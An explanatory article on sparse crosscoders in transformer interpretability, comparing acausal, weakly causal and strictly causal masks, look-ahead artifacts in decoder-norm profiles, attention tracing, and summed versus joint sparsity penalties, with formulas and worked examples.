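# Acausal and weakly causal crosscoders, and what their decoder norms show about features across layers

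## Sparse dictionaries that cover many layers at once

A crosscoder is a type of sparse dictionary, a tool that interpretability researchers use to study what happens inside a trained neural network. Sparse dictionaries rewrite a network's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Most cover one layer of the network. A crosscoder uses a single list for many layers, so one item can stand for the same thing in whichever layers it appears. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the design at the AI company Anthropic in a research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They asked readers to treat the note like results shown at a lab meeting, preliminary and less rigorous than their full papers.

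### What the residual stream holds

A language model of the transformer type splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream at some token after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream between that layer's attention and its MLP, then, leaving out normalisation steps,

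$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream after layer 10 is the original embedding plus the outputs of ten attention blocks and ten MLPs.

Layers write to the residual stream by adding to it, so whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues found hints of such clearing: some MLP neurons write nearly the opposite of what they read. They suspect that clearing is needed because the stream is crowded. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1.

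Researchers usually work from the assumption that the stream holds features, each with its own direction in the vector space. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), this means that if features with directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation vector is $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$, so features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. The same text allows for features that need more than one dimension. The assumption has known counterexamples, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

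A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. A model that represents more than $d$ features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it. Interference is less of a problem when features are sparse. Suppose two features share a single dimension, one as a positive number and the other as a negative one. If both are rare, they almost never occur together, so a readout that keeps positive values and sets the rest to zero (a ReLU) recovers the first feature almost perfectly. Flipping the sign before applying the ReLU recovers the second. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each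 feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Superposition is less well established in large language models than everyday use of the word suggests. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis there, partly because sparse dictionaries can produce interpretable items even where there is no superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder, for one layer

If an activation vector is a sum of a few overlapping directions, one can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for one layer. Its learned units are called latents here, and each latent has an encoder vector, which decides how active it is, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the activation of latent $i$ on an activation vector $x$, and the reconstruction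 $\hat{x}$, as

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i.$$

Training minimises the average over many tokens of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_i\|.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on latent activations, scaled by $\lambda$, that pushes most latents to zero on any given token.

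The penalty includes the factor $\|W^{dec}_i\|$, the length of the decoder vector, because a penalty on activations alone could be lowered just by rescaling. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector would halve such a penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. With the length included, this rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged too. Barez and colleagues describe a different fix, holding every decoder vector at length 1, as typical. For a single layer, the choice between the two is mostly a matter of convention. When a latent writes to several layers, free lengths let it write strongly to one layer and weakly to another, which makes the lengths worth studying.

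Templeton and colleagues trained three such SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Many papers call the units of an SAE "features". Shi and colleagues prefer "latents", because researchers still have to establish that a learned unit matches a feature of the model. In one example, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. SAEs using BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in a batch instead of applying a sparsity penalty, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent pointing close to them (a cosine similarity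 of 0.8 or more). In the same setting, TopK, which keeps the largest activations on each example separately, recovered 99.9% of the directions. So a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well with latents that don't match the true directions. This risk depends on details of the training method, and extending the dictionary to more layers doesn't remove it.

### Why cover several layers

An SAE is trained on the residual stream at a single layer, and there are two reasons to think this is too narrow.

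One is cross-layer superposition. Within a layer, superposition spreads a feature over several neurons; the conjecture is that models also spread features over several layers. The structure of the residual stream makes this less odd than it sounds. Ignore attention for a moment and let two consecutive MLPs act on a stream $h$. Together they add

$$\mathrm{MLP}_1(h) + \mathrm{MLP}_2\big(h + \mathrm{MLP}_1(h)\big).$$

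The second MLP receives the same $h$ as the first, plus the first MLP's output. If that extra input barely affects the feature, the two MLPs together add approximately $\mathrm{MLP}_1(h) + \mathrm{MLP}_2(h)$, which is what a single MLP with both sets of neurons would add. Lindsey and colleagues describe the two layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection from the earlier to the later. A computation that needs only one step can then be split between the two branches. They think this is natural wherever a model has more layers than the computation has steps.

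Templeton and colleagues had raised the same problem five months earlier. They argued that training puts little pressure on a model to keep a feature in one particular layer, so features may end up "smeared" over several, and they believed that this happens to many features in large models. They partly avoided the problem by studying the residual stream. Because the stream adds up the contributions of all earlier layers, an SAE at layer 20 may capture as one direction a feature that layers 12 to 20 built together, but it can't capture what layers 21 and 22 have yet to add. These arguments are based on model architecture, and neither text measures how common the smearing is.

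The other reason is persistence. A direction that one layer writes into the residual stream remains there for later layers to read, so when each layer has its own SAE, the later SAEs have to learn the same direction again. This reason doesn't depend on any conjecture about how features form.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the waste with a hypothetical case. Features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream by layer $L$. The MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, say by a logical "and", and all three features are still present at layer $L+4$.

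| | $L$ | $L+1$ | $L+2$ | $L+3$ | $L+4$ | Latents, one SAE per layer | Latents, ideal crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | present | present | present | present | present | 5 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | present | present | present | present | present | 5 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | | | forming | forming | present | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | | | | | 13 | 3 |

The causal diagram grows in the same way. With 13 latents, it has 14 arrows. Ten show only that a feature at one layer causes itself at the next (four each for features 1 and 2, and two for feature 3). The other four represent the computation of feature 3, with two going into each layer where it forms. With three latents, the diagram needs only two arrows, one from feature 1 to feature 3 and one from feature 2 to feature 3.

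Features 1 and 2 only persist across layers. Feature 3 also persists, but it is a small case of joint formation too, since two layers build it. Shi and colleagues insist on distinguishing persistence from joint formation. The distinction is needed because a feature that layer 5 writes once and later layers merely carry along is present at many layers, as is a feature that layers 5 to 9 build together, and a dictionary that covers all those layers may give each feature a single latent. *fmxcoders* (2026), which proposes a modified crosscoder, lists gradual emergence through successive stages of inference as another way features come to span layers.

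One could also train separate SAEs and then merge latents that fire on the same tokens, whereas a crosscoder does this grouping during training. Lindsey and colleagues grant that merging afterwards might work in theory, but they expect trouble in practice because SAE training is partly random, so two SAEs may split the same information into different latents.

### The crosscoder

The basic crosscoder changes the SAE in two places. Let $a^\ell(x)$ be the model's activation vector at layer $\ell$ on token $x$. The encoder has one weight matrix per layer, and it adds up what all of them deliver before it applies the ReLU:

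$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{enc}\, a^\ell(x) + b_{enc}\right).$$

The result is a single list of activations $f(x)$ that all the layers share. The decoder also has one matrix per layer, and each of these rebuilds its own layer from the shared list:

$$\hat{a}^\ell(x) = W^{\ell}_{dec}\, f(x) + b^{\ell}_{dec}.$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and charges every active latent for the vectors it writes:

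$$\sum_\ell \left\|a^\ell(x) - \hat{a}^\ell(x)\right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_\ell \left\|W^{\ell}_{dec,i}\right\|.$$

Lindsey and colleagues write this loss without the coefficient $\lambda$, which Barez and colleagues include. When the sums cover only one layer, all three formulas reduce to those of the SAE. The encoder here takes input from every covered layer, though other designs restrict which layers it can use. The sum of lengths in the penalty is one of several options. The covered activations can also come from outside the residual stream. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) allows MLP outputs as targets too. It also fixes the decoder bias at zero to avoid dividing it among the latents, and this has no meaningful effect on performance.

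On some token, the three encoder matrices of a three-layer crosscoder might contribute 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to one latent. If the latent's bias is −0.6, its activation is 1.0. If its decoder vectors have lengths 0.5, 2 and 1, it adds vectors of those lengths to the reconstructions of the first, second and third layers, and its sparsity penalty is $3.5\lambda$. On a token where its activation is 2, the added vectors are twice as long and the penalty doubles. The proportions between layers stay the same because the decoder weights are the same for every token.

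*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes drawbacks of that rigidity in designs where all layers share one set of activations. Each latent has only one activation per token, so its activity on a given sentence can't be plotted layer by layer. The encoder also needs the activations of every layer before it can compute anything. And the content of the residual stream at one token position may change a great deal with depth, from mostly the token and its position in early layers to more complex properties of the surrounding text in later layers, as attention brings in information from other positions.

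The same paper's own method instead trains one ordinary SAE on all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. A latent in that SAE can be active at layer 3 and inactive at layer 9 on the same token, but it has one decoder vector, so its direction is the same at every layer. Yun and colleagues had earlier fitted one dictionary to all layers in a similar way. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Yun and colleagues treat a feature as the same at two layers if it has the same direction in both, whereas in a crosscoder it is the same feature if it fires on the same inputs, even if its direction differs from layer to layer.

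Under this criterion, a feature that later layers rotate into a new direction can keep its single latent, whereas a dictionary with fixed directions would need a second one. But the criterion cannot distinguish a property the model represents at layer 3 from a different property it represents at layer 15 if the two occur on exactly the same tokens. One latent can cover both, with a different direction at each layer.

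The decoder norm of a latent at a given layer is the length (L2 norm) of the vector that the latent writes to that layer when its activation is 1. Its decoder-norm profile lists these norms layer by layer, often rescaled so that the largest is 1. For the three-layer latent above, the rescaled profile is 0.25, 1 and 0.5. The profile comes from the decoder alone, and the encoder has separate weights, so a latent can write to a layer from which it reads almost nothing. For this reason, *fmxcoders* disputes that evenly spread norms are a sign that a latent draws on many layers.

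## Choosing which layers a latent may read and write

The basic crosscoder reads and writes every layer it covers, but a designer can restrict both with a mask, a list of permitted pairs $(r, w)$ where $r$ is a layer a latent reads and $w$ is a layer it writes. A latent's decoder vectors all share one activation, so every layer it reads affects every layer it writes. A latent that reads layers 1 and 3 and writes layers 2 and 4 therefore needs four permitted pairs, including (3, 2), in which a later layer affects the reconstruction of an earlier one.

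### Three masks

In the basic version, which Lindsey and colleagues call an acausal crosscoder, the mask permits every pair of read layer $r$ and write layer $w$. A weakly causal crosscoder permits a pair only if $w \ge r$, so its latents write only to the layer they read and to later ones. In a strictly causal crosscoder, latents predict only what the model computes after the point they read. If latents read and write the residual stream after each layer, this means $w > r$.

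The table below shows the masks for a four-layer model. Each row is a layer that a latent reads. The four circles in each cell stand for layers 1 to 4, and a filled circle marks a layer that the latent may write.

| Layer read | Acausal | Weakly causal | Strictly causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ● ● ● ● | ● ● ● ● | ○ ● ● ● |
| 2 | ● ● ● ● | ○ ● ● ● | ○ ○ ● ● |
| 3 | ● ● ● ● | ○ ○ ● ● | ○ ○ ○ ● |
| 4 | ● ● ● ● | ○ ○ ○ ● | ○ ○ ○ ○ |
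| Permitted pairs | 16 | 10 | 6 |

The names describe the dictionary only. The language model computes its layers in order, whichever crosscoder someone trains on it.

The definition of a weakly causal crosscoder would allow a latent to read layers 1 and 2 together and write to layers 2, 3 and 4. The version that Lindsey and colleagues tested is narrower. Each latent has one encoder layer, reads from that layer alone, and writes to that layer and all later ones. If $f^r(x)$ lists the activations of the latents that read layer $r$, then

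$$f^{r}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{r}_{enc}\, a^{r}(x) + b^{r}_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat{a}^{w}(x) = b^{w}_{dec} + \sum_{r \le w} W^{r \to w}_{dec}\, f^{r}(x).$$

In the four-layer model, only the latents that read layer 1 can reconstruct layer 1, while latents from all four groups help reconstruct layer 4.

The best-known strictly causal design is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used to study two Anthropic models. A CLT latent reads the residual stream at one layer, where the stream enters that layer's MLP, and helps to predict the output of that MLP and of every later one. The formula has the same shape as the one above, with MLP outputs $y^w$ as the targets:

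$$\hat{y}^{w} = \sum_{r \le w} W^{r \to w}_{dec}\, f^{r}.$$

The activation function here is JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. By layer number, a CLT has the same ten pairs as the weakly causal column, including $r = w$. It is still strictly causal, because a latent reads from a layer before that layer's MLP has computed its output. To interpret a mask, one therefore needs to know which activations the latents read and which they predict.

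The choice of target also changes what a decoder vector describes. For a weakly causal latent trained on the residual stream, it describes what the stream contains at a layer, while for a CLT latent it describes what that layer's MLP adds. If the MLP of layer 5 writes a feature once and later layers only carry it along, the weakly causal latent has to write the feature at layer 5 and at every later layer. The CLT latent needs to write only to the MLP output of layer 5, since the later MLPs add nothing to the feature.

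Papers define "causal" differently. Barez and colleagues call a crosscoder causal if it reads only from layers at or before the current one, which is the weakly causal mask. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, causal crosscoders predict later layers from earlier ones and generalise transcoders, while acausal crosscoders predict the same layers they take as input. An ordinary SAE reads and writes one layer, so it is causal by the first definition and acausal by the second. A weakly causal crosscoder predicts both layers it reads and later ones, so it doesn't clearly fit either of the second paper's categories.

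Masks can also restrict each latent to nearby layers. Lindsey and colleagues tried "convolutional" crosscoders, in which each latent reads and writes a window of $K$ neighbouring layers. With $K = 1$ this is a set of separate SAEs, and with $K$ equal to the number of layers it is the acausal crosscoder. Within a window, later layers still affect the reconstruction of earlier ones.

### Look-ahead

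An acausal encoder can compute a latent's activation from a later layer, and the latent then helps reconstruct an earlier layer. This look-ahead can give the latent a large decoder norm at a layer that has no part in computing the feature.

In an invented example, a model detects at layer 6 that a passage is about French cooking. One latent of an acausal crosscoder represents this feature. Its encoder reads from layer 6, and the latent fires on 1% of all tokens, always with activation 1. Layer 2 does not represent cooking, but it has a direction for "France". That direction is present at strength 1 on 60% of the tokens where the cooking latent fires and on 1% of all other tokens.

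Suppose the crosscoder has no other latent that helps with the France direction. Training looks for the decoder vector and bias that make the squared error at layer 2 as small as possible. For a latent that is either 0 or 1, least squares gives the difference between the two averages:

$$0.60 - 0.01 = 0.59.$$

The cooking latent therefore gets a decoder vector of length 0.59 at layer 2 (somewhat shorter with a sparsity penalty), pointing along "France". On the tokens where the latent fires, this vector removes more than half of the squared error along that direction, so training tends to keep it. The 0.59 reflects a correlation between the cooking feature, which the model computes at layer 6, and "France", which is already present at layer 2. Someone who looked only at the decoder norms might wrongly conclude that the cooking feature is more than half formed at layer 2.

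A separate "France" latent would remove most of this problem. If it fired exactly when layer 2 carries the direction, it would explain the direction completely, and the cooking latent's norm at layer 2 would fall to zero. If it missed a random tenth of France tokens, least squares would leave the cooking latent with a norm of about 0.07 there. So the problem is worst when the dictionary is too small, or too heavily penalised, to give the earlier property its own latent.

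A weakly causal latent with its encoder at layer 6 can't write to layer 2, so it can't have a false decoder norm there. Latents that read layer 1 or layer 2 have to reconstruct the France direction at layer 2 instead.

The mask doesn't protect against this in the forward direction. Suppose a weakly causal latent reads "France" at layer 2, with the same percentages as before. The cooking feature is present at layer 6 on about 38% of the tokens where this latent fires, and on 0.4% of the rest. Without a separate cooking latent, least squares gives the France latent a component of about 0.37 along the cooking direction at layer 6. The model may have used "France" to compute the cooking feature, but it may equally have used other words that often accompany "France". The order of the layers rules out backward influence, but it doesn't establish that the France feature at layer 2 influenced the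 cooking feature at layer 6.

### Evidence split between two layers

An encoder restricted to one layer can detect features less accurately than one that reads several. Suppose layers 6 and 7 each give a reading of some feature. The reading averages 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and interference from other features adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. An encoder that reads one layer and fires above 0.5 makes a mistake on about 11% of tokens. If the noise in the two layers is independent, an encoder that averages both readings makes a mistake on about 4%.

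That is a favourable case for the two-layer encoder. In the residual stream, much of the noise at layer 6 carries over to layer 7, so averaging helps less. Splitting matters more when the covered activations are MLP outputs, which don't accumulate. If the MLPs of layers 6 and 7 each add half of a feature, neither output contains all of it.

A weakly causal latent that reads from layer 7 can't write to layer 6, even if layer 7 holds all the evidence for a feature that is already half formed at layer 6. Layer 6 needs a second latent, which reads the weaker signal there and so makes more mistakes. The second latent also writes to layer 7 and beyond, in the same direction as the first, so the feature is split between two latents, each with only part of the decoder norm. This is some of the duplication that crosscoders are supposed to remove, and it may help to explain why the weakly causal version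 in Lindsey and colleagues' tests needed a larger dictionary than the acausal one to perform as well.

An acausal encoder can combine layers but need not do so. *fmxcoders* points out that the reconstruction objective does not penalise a latent for depending entirely on one layer. To discourage this, it randomly masks layers during training. For every token, the mask sets each layer's input to the encoder to zero with probability $p$, while the decoder still has to reconstruct all the original layers. A latent that relies on a single layer then fails whenever that layer is masked, and the reconstruction error grows with $p$. This pushes latents to gather evidence from several layers, the opposite of what a window does. It should also encourage look-ahead, because when layer 2 is masked, the encoder has to infer it from the other layers, most of which come later.

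### Describing representations or describing computation

Which of these failures matters more depends on what the dictionary is for. Researchers writing on Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability work, distinguish finding out what a model represents from describing the computations built on those representations.

An acausal crosscoder is the natural choice for making a short list of the properties a model represents at any layer, with example text for each, because its encoder can use activations from every layer. Letting the encoder look ahead to later layers does little harm here, as long as nobody uses the decoder norms to infer where each feature arises. For that purpose, a norm at an early layer needs support from another test.

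Look-ahead is a serious defect for the second task, because explaining a computation means saying what caused what, and a cause has to be settled before its effect. An acausal latent's activation may depend on layer 15 even when the latent contributes to layer 3. Claiming that this latent's contribution at layer 3 caused something at layer 10 would be circular, since its activation may already reflect what happened at layer 10. The activation of a weakly causal latent with its encoder at layer 3 is fixed once the model has computed layer 3.

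This also allows a shortcut when researchers trace causes. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a latent $i$ that reads layer 10 and a latent $j$ that reads layer 1 and writes to all later layers. The contribution of $j$ to the input of $i$ is

$$f_j(x)\;\; W^{10}_{enc,i} \cdot W^{1 \to 10}_{dec,j},$$

the activation of $j$ times the overlap between what it writes to layer 10 and what $i$ reads there. If this is large, one can "hop back" from layer 10 to layer 1 in a single step, without the chain of duplicate latents that separate SAEs would produce. The shortcut has a price, which Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge: the causal story it gives probably differs from what the model does. If the MLPs of layers 4 and 7 renew or rotate the direction on its way, the single arrow leaves them out.

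Lindsey and colleagues also built a small weakly causal crosscoder around one MLP. Its encoder reads only the residual stream before the MLP, and its decoder reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. Latents that write mainly to the output may represent features that the MLP has newly computed, and the overlap calculation above shows which earlier latents feed them. One such latent fires on words that express uniqueness, such as "special" and "particular". Its strongest inputs each fire on one of these words in certain contexts. They report that they often saw an abstract feature fed by specific instances of it, but they don't give a count.

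A CLT goes further by replacing the MLPs' nonlinear computation with its own step from encoder to decoder. In a weakly causal crosscoder on the residual stream, the encoder works out which latents are active, but the model's own MLPs still do the computing between layers. Ameisen and colleagues use the CLT's replacement of the MLPs to make direct interactions between latents linear on a given prompt. Once they also hold the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the token embeddings, and terms for what the CLT failed to reconstruct. The CLT may still reach the right outputs through a different computation from the model's, so they test the resulting explanations by changing latents in the original model and observing the effects.

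### Why strictly causal designs miss attention

A latent in a CLT reads the residual stream at one token and predicts MLP outputs at that same token. This suits MLPs but not attention, which brings in information from other positions. Suppose attention at layer 8 copies a name from the start of a sentence to its end. An encoder that reads only the last token at layer 7 has no access to that name, so it can't predict attention's output. Lindsey and colleagues therefore state that the strictly causal crosscoders they describe can't capture the computation that attention layers perform.

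A weakly causal latent avoids part of the problem. If it reads the residual stream after layer 8, the stream already contains the name, so the latent can represent it, but this doesn't explain how the name got there.

Lindsey and colleagues proposed three remedies in 2024. The first is to use strictly causal crosscoders for the MLPs and treat attention as a fixed linear operation, using the attention pattern the model produced on a given prompt. The second is to combine strictly causal crosscoders for MLP outputs with weakly causal ones for attention outputs. The third is to develop interpretable replacements for the attention layers.

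Ameisen and colleagues took the first route. Each head in an attention layer selects which positions to draw on and moves information from them. Freezing the attention pattern keeps the movement of information in the explanation but leaves out how the head selects positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues with "Sally". With attention frozen, the explanation consists of a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". It leaves out why the model attended to the earlier word, which is the interesting part. They write that for many prompts, this omission makes such explanations useless.

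To explain a head's choice of position, they use the way it scores positions. Leaving aside normalisation and position-dependent adjustments, the score between a query position $q$, which receives information, and a key position $k$, which supplies it, is a product of the two residual stream vectors with a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$ between them. If a dictionary writes each vector as a sum of latents with decoder vectors $d_i$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

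$$h_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_k \;\approx\; \sum_{i,j} f_i(q)\, f_j(k)\;\, d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j,$$

plus terms for biases and reconstruction error. In the Aunt Sally case, the important heads turned out to search for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latent on the key side in those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

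Kamath and colleagues also had to find out which attention heads carry each link. The number of possible routes through heads between two transcoder latents grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, and making the transcoders cross-layer doesn't help. They tried three ways to break these routes into single steps. One was the multitoken transcoder, which attempted the third of the 2024 remedies. According to an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, its encoder reads each source token much as an SAE does, and each latent's activation then moves to other positions through its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Another, close to the second remedy, was to train SAEs on the output of every attention layer and use them alongside the transcoders.

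They settled for now on SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer, because the other two methods let errors build up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the explanations. They call the extension to weakly causal crosscoders straightforward. But this choice gives up the main advantage of transcoders, which is that links through an MLP are linear. Without that linearity, the links may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied.

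Anthropic has since used a weakly causal crosscoder this way in *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting attention heads (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). The tool breaks down attention scores using a crosscoder with 10 million latents. In one passage of verse, a head attends from the end of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The pair of latents that contributes most to the score is one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head appears to be matching rhymes.

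## Choosing the sparsity penalty on decoder norms

A mask fixes which layers a latent may write to, and training determines how strongly it writes to each. Reconstruction error favours longer decoder vectors where they help, while the sparsity penalty favours shorter ones. The penalty can combine a latent's decoder norms in more than one way, and the choice affects whether one latent or several represent a feature, as well as the shape of the decoder-norm profile.

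### Two ways to combine the norms

Let $n_{i,\ell} = \|W^{\ell}_{dec,i}\|$ be the decoder norm of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$. The basic crosscoder uses the summed-norm penalty:

$$P_{sum} = \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_\ell n_{i,\ell}.$$

The alternative is the joint-norm penalty:

$$P_{joint} = \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sqrt{\sum_\ell n_{i,\ell}^2}.$$

The square root is the length of the vector formed by concatenating a latent's decoder vectors. The three-layer latent described earlier, with norms 0.5, 2 and 1, has a summed norm of 3.5 and a joint norm of about 2.29. The two norms are equal for a latent that writes to only one layer.

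The joint norm looks like the natural choice, because a crosscoder is nearly an SAE trained on the activations of all layers stacked into one vector. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two have identical encoders and decoders and differ only in the penalty, since a stacked SAE would use the joint norm. The paper uses crosscoders for model diffing, which means they cover one layer in two models, here a base model and its chat-tuned version, instead of several layers in one model. Much of the evidence about penalties comes from model diffing, and the formulas carry over with "model" in place of "layer".

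Lindsey and colleagues used the summed norm in all their experiments, partly so that they could compare losses with those of SAEs trained on each layer. Suppose someone trains 18 SAEs, one per layer, with the same $\lambda$ and copies all their latents into one crosscoder, where each latent still reads from and writes to only its own layer. The crosscoder's summed-norm loss equals the SAEs' total loss, so if further training lowers it, the crosscoder has improved on the SAEs as measured by their own loss. With the joint norm, the crosscoder could lower its loss just by spreading latents over layers, without improving reconstruction.

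They also preferred the sum because it brings out latents specific to one layer or one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), confirm that for pairs of models, summing the separate norms encourages latents with a substantial norm in only one model, while computing a single norm over both models does not produce them.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the joint norm gives a better trade-off than the summed norm between reconstruction error and global L0, the number of latents active on a token when each counts once for the whole model. This makes sense because the summed norm smoothly approximates the number of active (latent, layer) pairs, so a latent that writes to ten layers counts roughly ten times, while global L0 counts it once. They suggest the joint norm for work that needs neither layer-specific latents nor a comparison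 with SAE losses.

### The price of a merged latent

Crosscoders are supposed to replace many copies of a feature with one latent. The table compares the two under each rule for a feature that is present in all 18 layers of a model, with the same decoder norm $n$ in each layer and the same activation $f$ on every token. The dictionary can hold either 18 latents that each write to one layer or a single latent that writes to all of them, and the reconstruction is the same. Penalties are in units of $\lambda f n$. BatchTopK has no penalty, so the table gives its number of active latents instead.

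| Rule | 18 single-layer latents | One latent for 18 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Summed norm | 18 | 18 |
| Joint norm | 18 | 4.24 |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 1 |

The joint norm of the merged latent is $\sqrt{18}\,n \approx 4.24n$. The second layer adds $0.41n$ to the norm, and each later layer adds less, down to $0.12n$ for the eighteenth. Under BatchTopK, merging frees 17 places among the active latents for other features. Both rules therefore reward merging directly, and might favor it even when it makes reconstruction somewhat worse.

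Under the summed norm, merging 18 latents into one doesn't change the penalty, but it frees the other 17 to represent something else. Lindsey and colleagues explain their crosscoders' efficiency per latent this way.

When capacity is limited, this gain favors broad features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the case of two models, where a shared latent incurs twice the penalty but removes twice the error. If a latent reduces the loss at all, the shared one therefore reduces it by twice as much. With 18 layers, the factor could be as high as 18. They argue that a latent confined to one model has to compensate by firing more often and on more kinds of text. In their real crosscoders, such latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

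They reproduced the effect with artificial activations. With 4,096 latents for 450 true features, shared and exclusive latents fired at similar rates. With 1,024 latents for 700 true features, the exclusive latents fired more often. Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment across layers, but the same competition would apply there and would make latents with a narrow profile harder to interpret, for reasons unrelated to depth.

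To fix this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared. These have the same decoder vector in both models and a penalty coefficient only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so they can fire often and absorb much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents then fired less often, and most of those the researchers found were interpretable. Applying the same method across layers would force each shared latent to keep one direction at every layer, which would lose a main advantage of crosscoders. The researchers also mention sharing only the norms, which would let the directions vary but make the norm profile flat by construction.

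The case for merging is weaker if the copies do not fire on exactly the same tokens. Minder and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to layers 6 and 9. Suppose both layers represent a concept on some tokens, only layer 6 represents it on others, and only layer 9 on the rest. The most interpretable dictionary has three latents, one for each case. But two latents can reconstruct the same activations if one writes to layer 6 whenever the concept is present there and the other does the same for layer 9.

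On tokens where both layers represent the concept, the two-latent version has two active latents and the three-latent version has one. The summed norm is the same for both versions, but the two-latent version needs fewer latents, so a shortage of dictionary space now favours separate latents for the two layers. Each latent then has a profile with a single peak, although the model represents the concept at both layers. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling, and they found signs of it in real crosscoders. The joint norm favours the three-latent version, because on the shared tokens one latent with norm $n$ at both layers adds $1.41n$ to the penalty instead of $2n$. BatchTopK also favours the three-latent version, provided the dictionary has room for the extra latent.

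### How each penalty changes a profile

Even when one latent represents a feature at every layer, the penalty changes that latent's decoder norms. For a single latent with fixed activations, the change has an exact formula.

Let $f$ be the latent's activation, and let $a_\ell$ be the part of the activation vector at layer $\ell$ that the bias and the other latents leave unexplained. Averages over tokens are written $E[\cdot]$. With the summed norm, each layer's decoder vector $d_\ell$ appears in its own part of the loss and nowhere else:

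$$E\left[\|a_\ell - f d_\ell\|^2\right] + \lambda E[f]\,\|d_\ell\|.$$

Expanding the square gives the terms that depend on $d_\ell$:

$$-2\, d_\ell \cdot E[f a_\ell] + E[f^2]\,\|d_\ell\|^2 + \lambda E[f]\,\|d_\ell\|.$$

Only the first of these depends on the vector's direction, and it is lowest when $d_\ell$ points along $E[f a_\ell]$. So the penalty does not rotate the vector. Once the direction is set, the loss depends only on the length $n_\ell$:

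$$-2\, n_\ell\, \|E[f a_\ell]\| + E[f^2]\, n_\ell^2 + \lambda E[f]\, n_\ell.$$

Setting the derivative to zero, and ruling out negative lengths, gives

$$n_\ell = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \|E[f a_\ell]\| - \lambda E[f]/2\right)}{E[f^2]}.$$

For the joint norm, the same steps apply to the long vector that joins all layers. Let $V = \sqrt{\sum_\ell \|E[f a_\ell]\|^2}$. Then

$$n_\ell = \frac{\|E[f a_\ell]\|}{E[f^2]} \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda E[f]}{2V}\right).$$

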